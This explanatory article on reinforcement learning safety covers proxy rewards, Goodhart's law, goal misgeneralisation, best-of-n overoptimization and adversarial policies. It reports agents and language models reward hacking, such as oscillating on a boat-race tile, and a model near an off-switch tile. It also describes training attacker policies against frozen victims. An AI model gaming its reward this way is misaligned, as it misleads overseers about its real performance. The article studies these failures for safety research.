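# Extreme and adversarial situations in reinforcement learning: how policies that behave safely can fail as agents grow more capable

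## Policies, proxy rewards and what "safe in typical conditions" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network.

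A policy can pass every test its designers give it and still fail badly in use. Safety researchers worry especially about extreme and adversarial situations. Extreme situations are rare in or absent from the policy's training and testing, and the agent reaches them without anyone trying to make it fail. Adversarial situations are ones that something, such as a human attacker or an automated search, picks out because the policy fails in them. Both are defined by contrast with typical conditions, which are the range of situations, weighted by how often they occur, on which the designers trained and tested the policy.

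### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

Section 1.6, *Prototypical Applications*, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes a wheeled robot that carries parcels, mail and coffee around an office and should be "useful as well as safe". A much simpler version of this robot is enough to define the terms. It starts each trip in the mail room with one parcel for a desk on the far side of the building. It can take a short route through the kitchen or a long one along the corridor.

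A state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next; here it is just the robot's location. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as turning towards the kitchen. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, the reward for each step, and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

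In this invented example, the robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. It loses 1 point for the time it takes to turn out of the mail room. It loses another point each time it tries to cross the kitchen. Four times in five it gets across; otherwise somebody is in the way and it tries again. If it takes the corridor, which is always clear, it loses 3 points.

A policy may be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or it may choose by chance. Even small problems allow a great many policies. *12.5 Decision Processes*, from the same textbook, describes a grid of 100 cells with four actions in each, which has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, deterministic policies.

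The return is the total reward over one trip, and the expected return is its average over all possible random outcomes. For tasks that never end, the total could grow without limit, so researchers usually discount later rewards. They choose a number γ below 1 and multiply the reward at the next step by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with a high expected return.

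### Occupancy: where a policy spends its time

The expected return can also be computed from how often, on average, the robot takes each action in each state, instead of by adding up rewards during a trip. These average counts are the policy's occupancy measure, and much of the theory of how rewards go wrong relies on them. Suppose the robot turns towards the kitchen on 80% of its trips. It needs 1.25 attempts on average to get through, so it makes an average of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 kitchen attempt per trip. The other figures are calculated the same way.

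| State and action | Occupancy | Reward in the program | What the staff would say it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room, turn to kitchen | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Mail room, turn to corridor | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Kitchen, drive on | 1.0 | 7 | 2 |
| Corridor, drive on | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| **Expected return** | | **7.4** | **2.4** |

The 7 for the kitchen is the average result of one attempt, which has an 80% chance of earning 10 points and loses 1 point for time. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the products gives 7.4. The two methods must agree because a visit to a given state-action pair earns the same average reward whenever it happens in the trip, so the sum can run over pairs instead of moments.

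Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, state the general version with discounting. The occupancy η(s, a) of action a in state s is the sum, over all times t, of γ to the power t multiplied by the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at that time. The expected return is then

J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. Discounted occupancies always add up to 1/(1 − γ), as a lemma in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows, which comes to 100 when γ is 0.99. The robot's trips end by themselves and need no discount, and its occupancies add up to 2.2, the average number of decisions in a trip.

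The occupancy measure also determines the policy in the states the agent visits. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the probability of choosing an action by dividing the action's occupancy by the total occupancy of its state. For the turn to the kitchen, this is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. In states the agent never visits, the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. A robot that always takes the corridor has the same expected return whatever its policy would do in the kitchen, so its score gives no information about how it would behave there.

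Rarely visited states are nearly as bad. Suppose that once in a million trips the robot meets a half-closed fire door and wrecks it, losing 1,000 points. The accident lowers the expected return by only 0.001, so training based on the return does almost nothing to correct the behavior, and the accident will most likely never happen during training.

### The true reward and the proxy

The last column of the table subtracts 5 points for each attempt because people carrying hot drinks have to dodge the robot in the kitchen. Nobody wrote that penalty into the program. The true reward is what the designers and the people around the robot want, and the agent trains on a proxy reward, which is an imperfect measure of it. Karwowski and colleagues argue that imperfect proxies are normal, because a complex task is extremely hard to capture in a formula and learning a reward from human feedback introduces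 its own errors.

Because the occupancies do not depend on the reward, one policy can have both scores. A robot that always takes the corridor earns 6 points by either measure. A robot that always takes the kitchen earns 7.75 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true reward. Training on the proxy moves the robot from the corridor to the kitchen, and its recorded score improves all the way. (The general tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once someone optimises it goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

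### Two places where the failure can sit

The kitchen robot does exactly what its reward favours, but agents can also fail when the reward is right. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments to separate these two kinds of failure. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designer wants. The researchers call a problem a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical.

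Their boat race is a specification problem. The designer wants laps around a track, but the reward is 3 points each time the boat enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and a boat that steps back and forth on one tile collects as much as a boat that races. This is reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy without serving the true reward. In their lava world, by contrast, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test moves the bridge by one cell. The reward is correct in both versions, but an agent that memorized the old path walks into the lava.

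Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote these environments as text and gave them to language models. When they trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on the boat race, the proxy reward rose to about 22 while the true reward ended near zero. A policy that completed laps would have earned a true reward of around 50. The other kind of failure appeared in the lava world, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged −34 when about 40 was possible. In one episode it moved up into the lava after wrongly concluding that it was opposite the gap. Training on the correct reward fixed this problem in the smaller models they trained, but more training on the boat race only strengthened the habit of moving back and forth.

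The untrained models got their scores with prompts that did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one of them, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its true score on the boat race rose from −9 to 22. So some of what looked like gaming came from not knowing the task, though 22 is still less than half of the maximum.

Alignment researchers often make a similar distinction between reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, the terms used in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). In goal misgeneralisation, a system stops following the intended objective when its surroundings change. This is narrower than all cases where the policy acts badly although the reward is right, which also include plain mistakes like GPT-5-mini's.

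### What a good test record shows

Suppose the robot makes 10,000 test trips and something goes wrong on ten of them. This record gives an estimate of the robot's failure probability, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) define in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Let x be the conditions at the start of a trip and f(x) the probability that the robot fails from there. The failure probability is the average of f(x), with each x weighted by how often it occurs.

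Two robots that each fail on one trip in a thousand can fail in very different ways. One might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on every trip. The other might fail only when a fire door is half closed, which happens on one trip in a thousand, but fail every time it happens. The half-closed door is the second robot's failure region, the set of situations in which it goes badly wrong. The two robots are equally safe in the building where they were tested. If builders move in and leave the doors half closed, the second robot will fail repeatedly, and its owners could not have predicted this from its average failure rate.

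"Safe in typical conditions" therefore means that the average failure rate is low over a particular mix of situations. That rate also depends on what the testers count as a failure, so the kitchen robot would score very well if they judged it by the proxy reward.

A good score also doesn't show why the agent behaved well. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's environments, safe behaviour means not resisting a tile that may switch the agent off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got nearly the best possible true score there, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. There is little reason to expect it to behave as well if the tile were labelled more clearly.

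A worst-case claim, by contrast, is that f(x) stays below some bound for every x in a stated set, including rare ones and ones an adversary would choose. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains that a worst-case guarantee for an algorithm frees users from having to know which inputs matter for their application, whereas average-case analysis needs a probability distribution over inputs. No policy can deliver the parcel if the floor gives way, so a claim about all situations would be false of every robot. A useful claim must specify which doors, floors and people it covers.

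*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research must bound the worst outcomes, because excellent average performance can hide rare, severe failures. Whether such a bound is necessary depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### Low stakes and high stakes

If a company has 1,000 robots that each make 50 trips a day, and one trip in 10,000 fails, it will average five failures a day. The company will hardly notice if each failure is a parcel left on the wrong desk, but it cannot run the fleet with the same failure rate if each one is a robot driving into someone at the top of a staircase.

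In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes when we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much damage.

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities: ρ, the largest difference in value that a single decision can make; k, the number of decisions before new data can affect behaviour; and T, the total number of decisions. The system's total value should fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than the order of ρk√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring the constant factor, the allowed shortfall over a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is 0.01 per decision. Early mistakes therefore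 matter less and less to the average, and their effect is small overall if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for convex loss functions, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but Christiano has only a heuristic argument for neural networks.

The argument also assumes that the objective is correct. Low stakes make policy failures much less dangerous, because the system learns from them, but they don't correct a bad proxy reward. A robot that retrains every night on the wrong reward becomes more and more likely to stay in the kitchen. Christiano himself thinks a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong, through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

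Whether stakes are low depends more on the deployment than on the policy. Buhl and colleagues sketch a research agent that works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. Its operators then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues argue that a small rate of bad outputs is tolerable in this setting, assuming the isolation holds and the agent is not extremely superhuman.

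*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one with both an ordinary measure of average performance and a notion of catastrophic failure, where the aim is to avoid even one such failure in deployment. According to the paper, training may leave a catastrophic failure uncorrected because it arises only in conditions unlike those of training, or because it is so improbable that it has not come up yet. The paper notes that people might closely inspect a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, compared with hundreds of millions in use.

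Engineers who work with high stakes specify a very low acceptable failure rate. Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. For that company, a policy that crashes more often than once per 100 million miles does more harm than not driving at all, however well it performs in ordinary tests. Confirming such a low rate by driving would take at least 100 million miles.

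All of these figures describe a policy under a fixed mix of situations. A more capable agent may change that mix, because it can reach places and find options that a weaker agent in the same building never would. Does growing capability bring failure regions within an agent's reach faster than it removes them? If so, can anyone estimate the danger beforehand and contain it by stopping the optimisation early or limiting how the agent is used?

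## Extreme situations: where selection leads past the evidence

An extreme situation is one that a robot's tests probably didn't include. The definition depends on the set of tests and on a quantity that describes the situation, such as the wind speed, the number of people in the kitchen or the proxy reward itself. A situation is extreme if values of that quantity at least as far out are so rare in typical conditions that the tests probably contained none, or if they never occur in typical conditions. A situation selected because the policy fails there is called adversarial instead.

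If an event occurs on a fraction q of trips, the probability that it never occurs in m independent test trips is (1 − q)^m. For 10,000 test trips, this probability is above one half if the event occurs less often than about once in 14,000 trips. The half-closed fire door, which the robot meets once in a million trips, is therefore extreme for an owner with 10,000 trips on record, though an owner with ten million would almost certainly have seen it.

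Many extreme situations are harmless, but nobody has tested the policy in them. Some arise by chance. An agent can also reach one by searching for a high score, and theorists have mostly studied this second case.

### Selecting for noise and leaving the tested range

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant listed four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalises the list. In its setup, a regulator wants states with a high value of a goal G but can only measure a proxy M, so the regulator allows only states where M is at least some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure.

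Two of the four mechanisms, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only this selection. Causal Goodhart also requires someone to intervene on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so training produces longer answers that are no better. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals.

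Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. In the simplest model, M equals G plus a normally distributed error, so a high M is probably partly due to luck. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The best scorer among 100 options has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true value of 1.77; among 10,000 options, these rise to 5.45 and 2.72. The gap between score and true value grows, but so does the true value, and the top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player but will probably be a good one.

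Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high values of a proxy leads to cases where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary basketball players would predict that Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would be a star player, but he needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the designers fit a formula that is too simple but has only small errors in the range they observed. Suppose the true reward for driving at speed x is x − 0.1x², and the designers, who tested only speeds up to 1, use x as the proxy. The proxy is off by at most 0.1 in the tests, but at speed 20 it is 20 while the true reward is −20.

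The other form is a change in regime, where the designers have the right relationship for the observed region but a different one applies outside it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, and the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In the driving example, precise enough measurements at low speeds could have revealed the squared term, but no amount of data from below a regime boundary will reveal what happens above it.

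*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning. A designer with a trustworthy probability distribution over the possible risks could allow for them in advance, but such a distribution is hard to obtain for events outside anyone's experience.

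### Distribution shift and goal misgeneralisation

Distribution shift occurs when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in training. If builders move into the office and prop the fire doors half open, they cause a distribution shift whatever the robot does. Extremal Goodhart is a special case in which the optimisation causes the shift. Even if the building and the available options stay the same, a more thorough search will select options that a weaker one never found.

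Goal misgeneralisation also appears when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated it in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

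This agent had no trouble navigating or picking things up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that reinforcement learning can produce agents whose behaviour stays coherent and goal-directed outside their training conditions. Their training scores don't show which goal they follow. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) classes mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately "non-distinguishing", because an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests there. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests lead to visibly different behaviour.

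More varied training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. An agent trained with coins spread over just the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level.

A maze full of keys can be an extreme situation because it lies outside the training mix. But the agent did not reach this situation by searching for a high score, and the reward for opening chests was correct. Extreme situations can expose either a fault in the proxy, as in extremal Goodhart, or a fault in the policy, as in the goal misgeneralisation seen here. The researchers chose their test mazes to separate the two goals, so the results show that the failure is possible but do not measure how often it would happen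 in use.

### How selection magnifies rare events

In the essay *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant uses draws from a standard normal distribution to show how a search changes the odds. The chance that a single draw exceeds 4 is 0.0032%. (He gives 0.006%, the chance of landing more than 4 from zero in either direction.) The chance that the best of 100,000 draws exceeds 4 is 1 − (1 − 0.000032)^100,000, or about 96%. Garrabrant notes that any optimisation, adversarial or not, has drastic effects on small probabilities and small errors.

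This helps if the rare draws are good. Suppose instead that one option in 10,000 is faulty, with a score of 100 and a true value of −10. Every other option has a true value drawn from a standard normal distribution and a score equal to that value. Someone compares n options and picks the one with the highest score.

If any of the n options is faulty, a faulty option wins, because no sound option scores 100. The chance of having at least one faulty option is p = 1 − 0.9999^n. Otherwise the best of the n sound options wins, and its average value m is 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The winner's expected true value is therefore (1 − p)m − 10p.

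| Options compared | Chance that one is faulty | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.48 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 12.4 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 64.6 | −4.9 |

As n grows, the score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at about 2.5 when n is around 250 and drops below zero near n = 3,000, where choosing at random would do as well. An auditor who checks 100 options at random has a 99% chance of finding no faulty one, and would then report perfect agreement between score and true value. That report is correct for scores below about 5, but nearly every option above that is faulty, so this is a change in regime. Methods such as quantilizers, which choose at random among the higher-scoring options, exist partly to avoid this problem.

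The fault would win almost as reliably with a score of 6 instead of 100, because selection depends only on the ranking, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, a study of choosing the best of N answers from a language model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with an even narrower margin. A language model gives a good answer 49% of the time (reward 0.62), a mediocre one 49% of the time (reward 0.48) and a "hack" 2% of the time (reward 0.64). The hack is the least acceptable of the three. The correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, but choosing the highest-reward answer out of 100 will produce the hack 87% of the time.

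Heavy selection also turns small differences in the target into large differences in the result. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a search looks through random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers to choose from, the chosen number is near 1 about 51% of the time and near 0 otherwise. With 10,000, it is practically certain to be near 1. If the target is instead the number furthest from 0.501, the result is almost the same with ten numbers, but with 10,000 the chosen number is near 0. A designer who tried both targets with a weak search would see almost no difference between them.

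### When extremes do no harm

Comparing more options does not always lead to a worse choice. Suppose the score is the true value plus an error that is independent of the true value, so good and bad options are equally likely to have an error of any given size. The outcome then depends on the tails of the distributions of true value and error, that is, on how quickly large values become rare in each.

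To score at least 100, an option worth 2 needs an error of at least 98, and an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 100. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, a power law and a standard example of a heavy tail, the smaller error is only about 6% more likely, so the score gives almost no information about which option is better. If the chance falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the smaller error is about 7 times as likely, and that ratio stays the same however high the score. With standard normal errors, it is about e^198 times as likely, so a very high score is overwhelming evidence of quality.

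El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases, all with independent errors:

| True value | Error | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Expected true value rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising, though the correlation among the top scorers slowly falls to zero |
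| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers |

Further selection is useless under weak Goodhart and harmful under strong Goodhart. For errors with thick tails, one proposed rough limit for safe selection is that the selected fraction should not go below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. A correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, allows selecting only about the top half. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

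In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results about accepting only options whose score exceeds a threshold. The expected true value of the accepted options grows without bound as the threshold rises if the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has a finite average and no upper limit. If the error is instead heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value returns to the average of unselected options as the threshold rises. They call this second result catastrophic Goodhart.

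The term "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. If the error is independent of the true value, selecting high scorers does at least as well on average as choosing at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Under catastrophic Goodhart, selection does no better than random choice. It does worse only when large errors tend to occur with bad options, as with the one-in-10,000 fault.

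### Penalties for drifting from a starting policy

Developers who train language models on a reward learned from human judgements usually try to keep the policy within the evidence. They start with a base policy and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the new policy moves away from it. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when the policies behave identically and grows when the new policy favours things that the base policy rarely does.

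Kwa and colleagues show that such a penalty does not rule out catastrophic Goodhart if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed. The new policy can behave like the base policy almost always and, with a small probability c/t, produce something with a reward above t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. If the base policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ and c is 10, a threshold of 1,000 gives a divergence of 0.15, and a threshold of a million gives 0.0003. The policy can therefore reach any average reward with a penalty arbitrarily close to zero. With an exponential tail, the same method requires a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

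For language models, the proof assumes that each step adds a piece of text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, but it does not assume independent errors. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the base gains almost nothing in true value, however high its proxy reward. But the theorem only proves that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed penalty will more often raise both the reward and the divergence, which could allow real improvement, and they note that a bounded or light-tailed reward removes the problem. They also prove that the best policy's true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, the true value has no upper limit, and the total reward has a continuous distribution.

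*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the best of n answers avoids this severe form for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones. The proxy reward of the chosen answer grows no faster than a power of log n, but this bound does not keep the true reward high. Gui and colleagues prove that when the true reward is bounded and independent errors have tails heavier than exponential, the true reward of the best of n answers still falls back to the average as n grows.

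### When errors go with bad options

Few real errors are likely to be independent of an option's true value. A fault in a scoring program often affects one kind of option, and that kind may be unusually bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, so a simple check would not reveal a problem. However, the error has a thicker tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter in this case, the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit.

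Heavy tails are not even necessary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect answers vary more. In a large enough sample, the best incorrect answer will beat the best correct one. They estimate the crossover at

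n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong answers. If correct answers average 1 point more and have a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have one of 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it comes at about 7. The formula is only an approximation, but it shows how sensitive the safe number of answers is to a quantity that few people measure.

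Gui and colleagues prove something similar for true rewards on a continuous scale. If the errors are normally distributed but vary most at one true reward, the selected option's true reward converges to that value, even if that value is far below average. In one simulation that failed this way, the scores still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time.

Dependence between the goal and the error can also be harmless. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the two be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the goal averages about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes a + c positive, so this average keeps rising with m. If the error varied more and ran strongly against the goal, a + c could be negative, and selection would lower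 the goal. They also give a heavy-tailed case where large errors go with poor options and selection drives the goal to its minimum. In that case, a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster, so heavier tails aren't always worse.

### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as people would. When they gave one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, 16,000 short texts generated by a chatbot, the rewards looked approximately normally distributed. This was less clear for 30,000 texts of random symbols. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring texts. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a divergence of about 13, whereas the theorem describes a large gain at little divergence. However, they did not search all possible texts, and a light tail in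 the reward does not show that its errors are independent of quality. They suspect dependence, because earlier experiments had found that optimising reward models of this kind lowers true performance.

To show how much dependence matters, they give a counterexample with no heavy tails at all. True values are standard normal, and scores are exact except for options worth between −1 and 1, which receive an unbiased normal error with a variance of 4. Almost every very high score then belongs to one of these middling options, so the expected true value can't rise above 1. (They put the limit at 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

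Gui and colleagues tested the link between score and quality directly, with 13 reward models on five sets of problems whose answers a program can check. In six of the 65 combinations of model and problem set, all in programming, the top-scoring answers were worse than average. With the Eurus-RM-7B model, correctness peaked when selecting the highest-scoring of 2 answers and had fallen by about 6 percentage points when selecting from 32. With three other models, any selection reduced correctness. One of the three was Starling-7B, which appears to be the model whose rewards Kwa and colleagues found to be light-tailed. The spread of the scores in the tail also poorly predicted which combinations would fail. Failure depended on which answers were in the tail, and those have to be checked to find out whether they are correct.

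The other 59 combinations are evidence that extreme scores are often harmless, but only for moderate searches, since each problem came with 32 answers. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until someone compares about 1/δ answers. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers would therefore hardly ever have appeared.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system, a large search selected an algorithm that did poorly on the real goal. They generated 100,000 algorithms and picked the one that scored best on a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how addictive the content was. Although the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, the winner scored 61,099 on the measure and only 986 on the goal. Another algorithm would have scored 56,539 on the goal. They acknowledge that it is a toy model, but its heavy-tailed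 errors arose from a mistaken belief about users, without their choosing in advance how heavy the tail would be.

### A storm, a diet and an honest search

Suppose a company tests delivery robots for ten years before sending them outdoors. A storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has a 90% chance of not occurring during the tests, so it is an extreme situation. It is not a case of Goodhart's law, because the storm occurs regardless of the robots' objective. A robot may fall over even if the proxy and the true reward match perfectly in a storm. The storm becomes an adversarial situation if a thief waits for it because he knows that robots fall over in high winds.

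A sugar-rich diet is an example of extremal Goodhart. The human taste for sugar developed when sugar was scarce and eating more of it helped people survive. People then became much better at getting what they liked, and their diets moved into a range where more sugar does harm. Whether sugar failed as a proxy depends on the goal. It still provides calories, but it stopped being a good proxy for health once extra calories were no longer good for people. Artificial sweeteners are a different case because they separate sweetness from calories at ordinary levels of sweetness, so people can be misled without going to an extreme.

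The scoring fault found by honest search is the hardest to classify, because the search picks a terrible option out of 10,000, as an attacker might. The situation is extreme and not adversarial because the search responds only to the score, and would have picked the same option if it had really been worth 100. An attacker who wants to do harm would drop the option on learning that it was good.

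## Adversarial situations: inputs chosen because the policy fails on them

A situation is adversarial if some process selected it because the policy fails there. The test is whether the process would still have selected the situation if the policy handled it well. For example, a thief might wait for a storm to rob delivery robots because they fall over in high winds. This is adversarial, because the thief would have no reason to wait if the robots could stay upright. A robot that is simply caught in a storm is not in an adversarial situation, because the storm would have come either way.

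Whether a situation is extreme or adversarial depends on how it came about, so the same half-closed fire door can be either. If builders leave it that way, the robot meets an extreme situation. If a bored employee has watched one robot crash into a half-closed door and sets up another door the same way, the situation is adversarial. A safety tester who hunts for crashes also creates adversarial situations, as does a program that tries thousands of door positions and keeps the ones that cause a crash, so malice is not required.

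### What a failure rate is worth against an opponent

The two robots each fail on one trip in a thousand, but only one is vulnerable to an opponent. It fails at half-closed fire doors, so the opponent can stop it every time by half closing a door.

The failure rate in tests is Σ P(x) · f(x), where P(x) is the frequency of situation x and f(x), as before, is the chance of failure in it. An opponent replaces P with another distribution Q, and the failure rate becomes Σ Q(x) · f(x). If the opponent can make each situation at most w times as common as it was in tests, then Q(x) ≤ w · P(x) for every x, so the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of w.

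With w = 10, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to one in 100,000 at worst. But if an opponent can prop a door half open on every trip, a situation that occurred once in a million trips can occur every time. Then w is a million, and the formula only guarantees that the failure rate is at most 1. A low failure rate in tests is therefore reassuring only if something limits what the opponent can bring about.

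The opponent also has to find the failure. Trying situations at random would take a million attempts on average, but a search that uses near misses to choose what to try next can be far quicker.

### Altered observations, legal moves and gamed metrics

The most direct attack is to alter the policy's observations, for example by changing a few pixels in a camera image. Most early research on attacking reinforcement learning assumed the attacker could do this. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that real attackers rarely can. A pedestrian can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by doing something in front of the camera, and can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

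An opponent can also make a policy fail while acting within the rules. In chess, a player's legal moves may lead to a position that the other side plays badly, even though the other side sees the board correctly. The attacker only has to act in the same environment as the policy and does not need access to its sensors.

People can also adapt to a metric once they know what it is. Suppose the office robot delivers parcels marked "urgent" first. When the designers collected their data, the staff marked 10 parcels in every 100, and 9 of those really were urgent. Once the staff notice that marked parcels arrive sooner, they mark 60 in every 100, including the 10 that really are urgent. The share of marked parcels that are urgent falls from 90% to 17%.

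This is adversarial Goodhart, the mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's list that involves another agent with its own goals. The situation counts as adversarial even though nobody in the office wants the robot to fail, because the staff would have no reason to mismark parcels if the robot could recognise a false mark. The designers could not have found the problem in their data, since the staff had no motive to mismark anything until the robot started to use the marks.

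### How to train an attacker

An adversarial policy is trained to make another policy, called the victim, perform badly. Gleave and colleagues trained such policies for two-player games between simulated robots. The attacker controls one robot and wins by the game's ordinary rules.

They begin by freezing the victim, so that it plays but no longer learns. This turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process for the attacker, because the victim is now just part of the environment. When the attacker takes action a in state s, the victim draws its own action b from its fixed policy π, and the chance of reaching the next state s′ is

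T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T gives the rules of the original game and the sum runs over the victim's actions. The attacker starts with a random policy and plays game after game. It receives a positive reward when it wins and a negative one when it loses or draws, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to wins more likely. If the designers later retrain the victim, the attacker's owner can freeze the new version and start again.

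The attacker needs to see only the victim's actions, not its weights. Freezing the victim is also realistic, since Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining doesn't introduce new faults. Their attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

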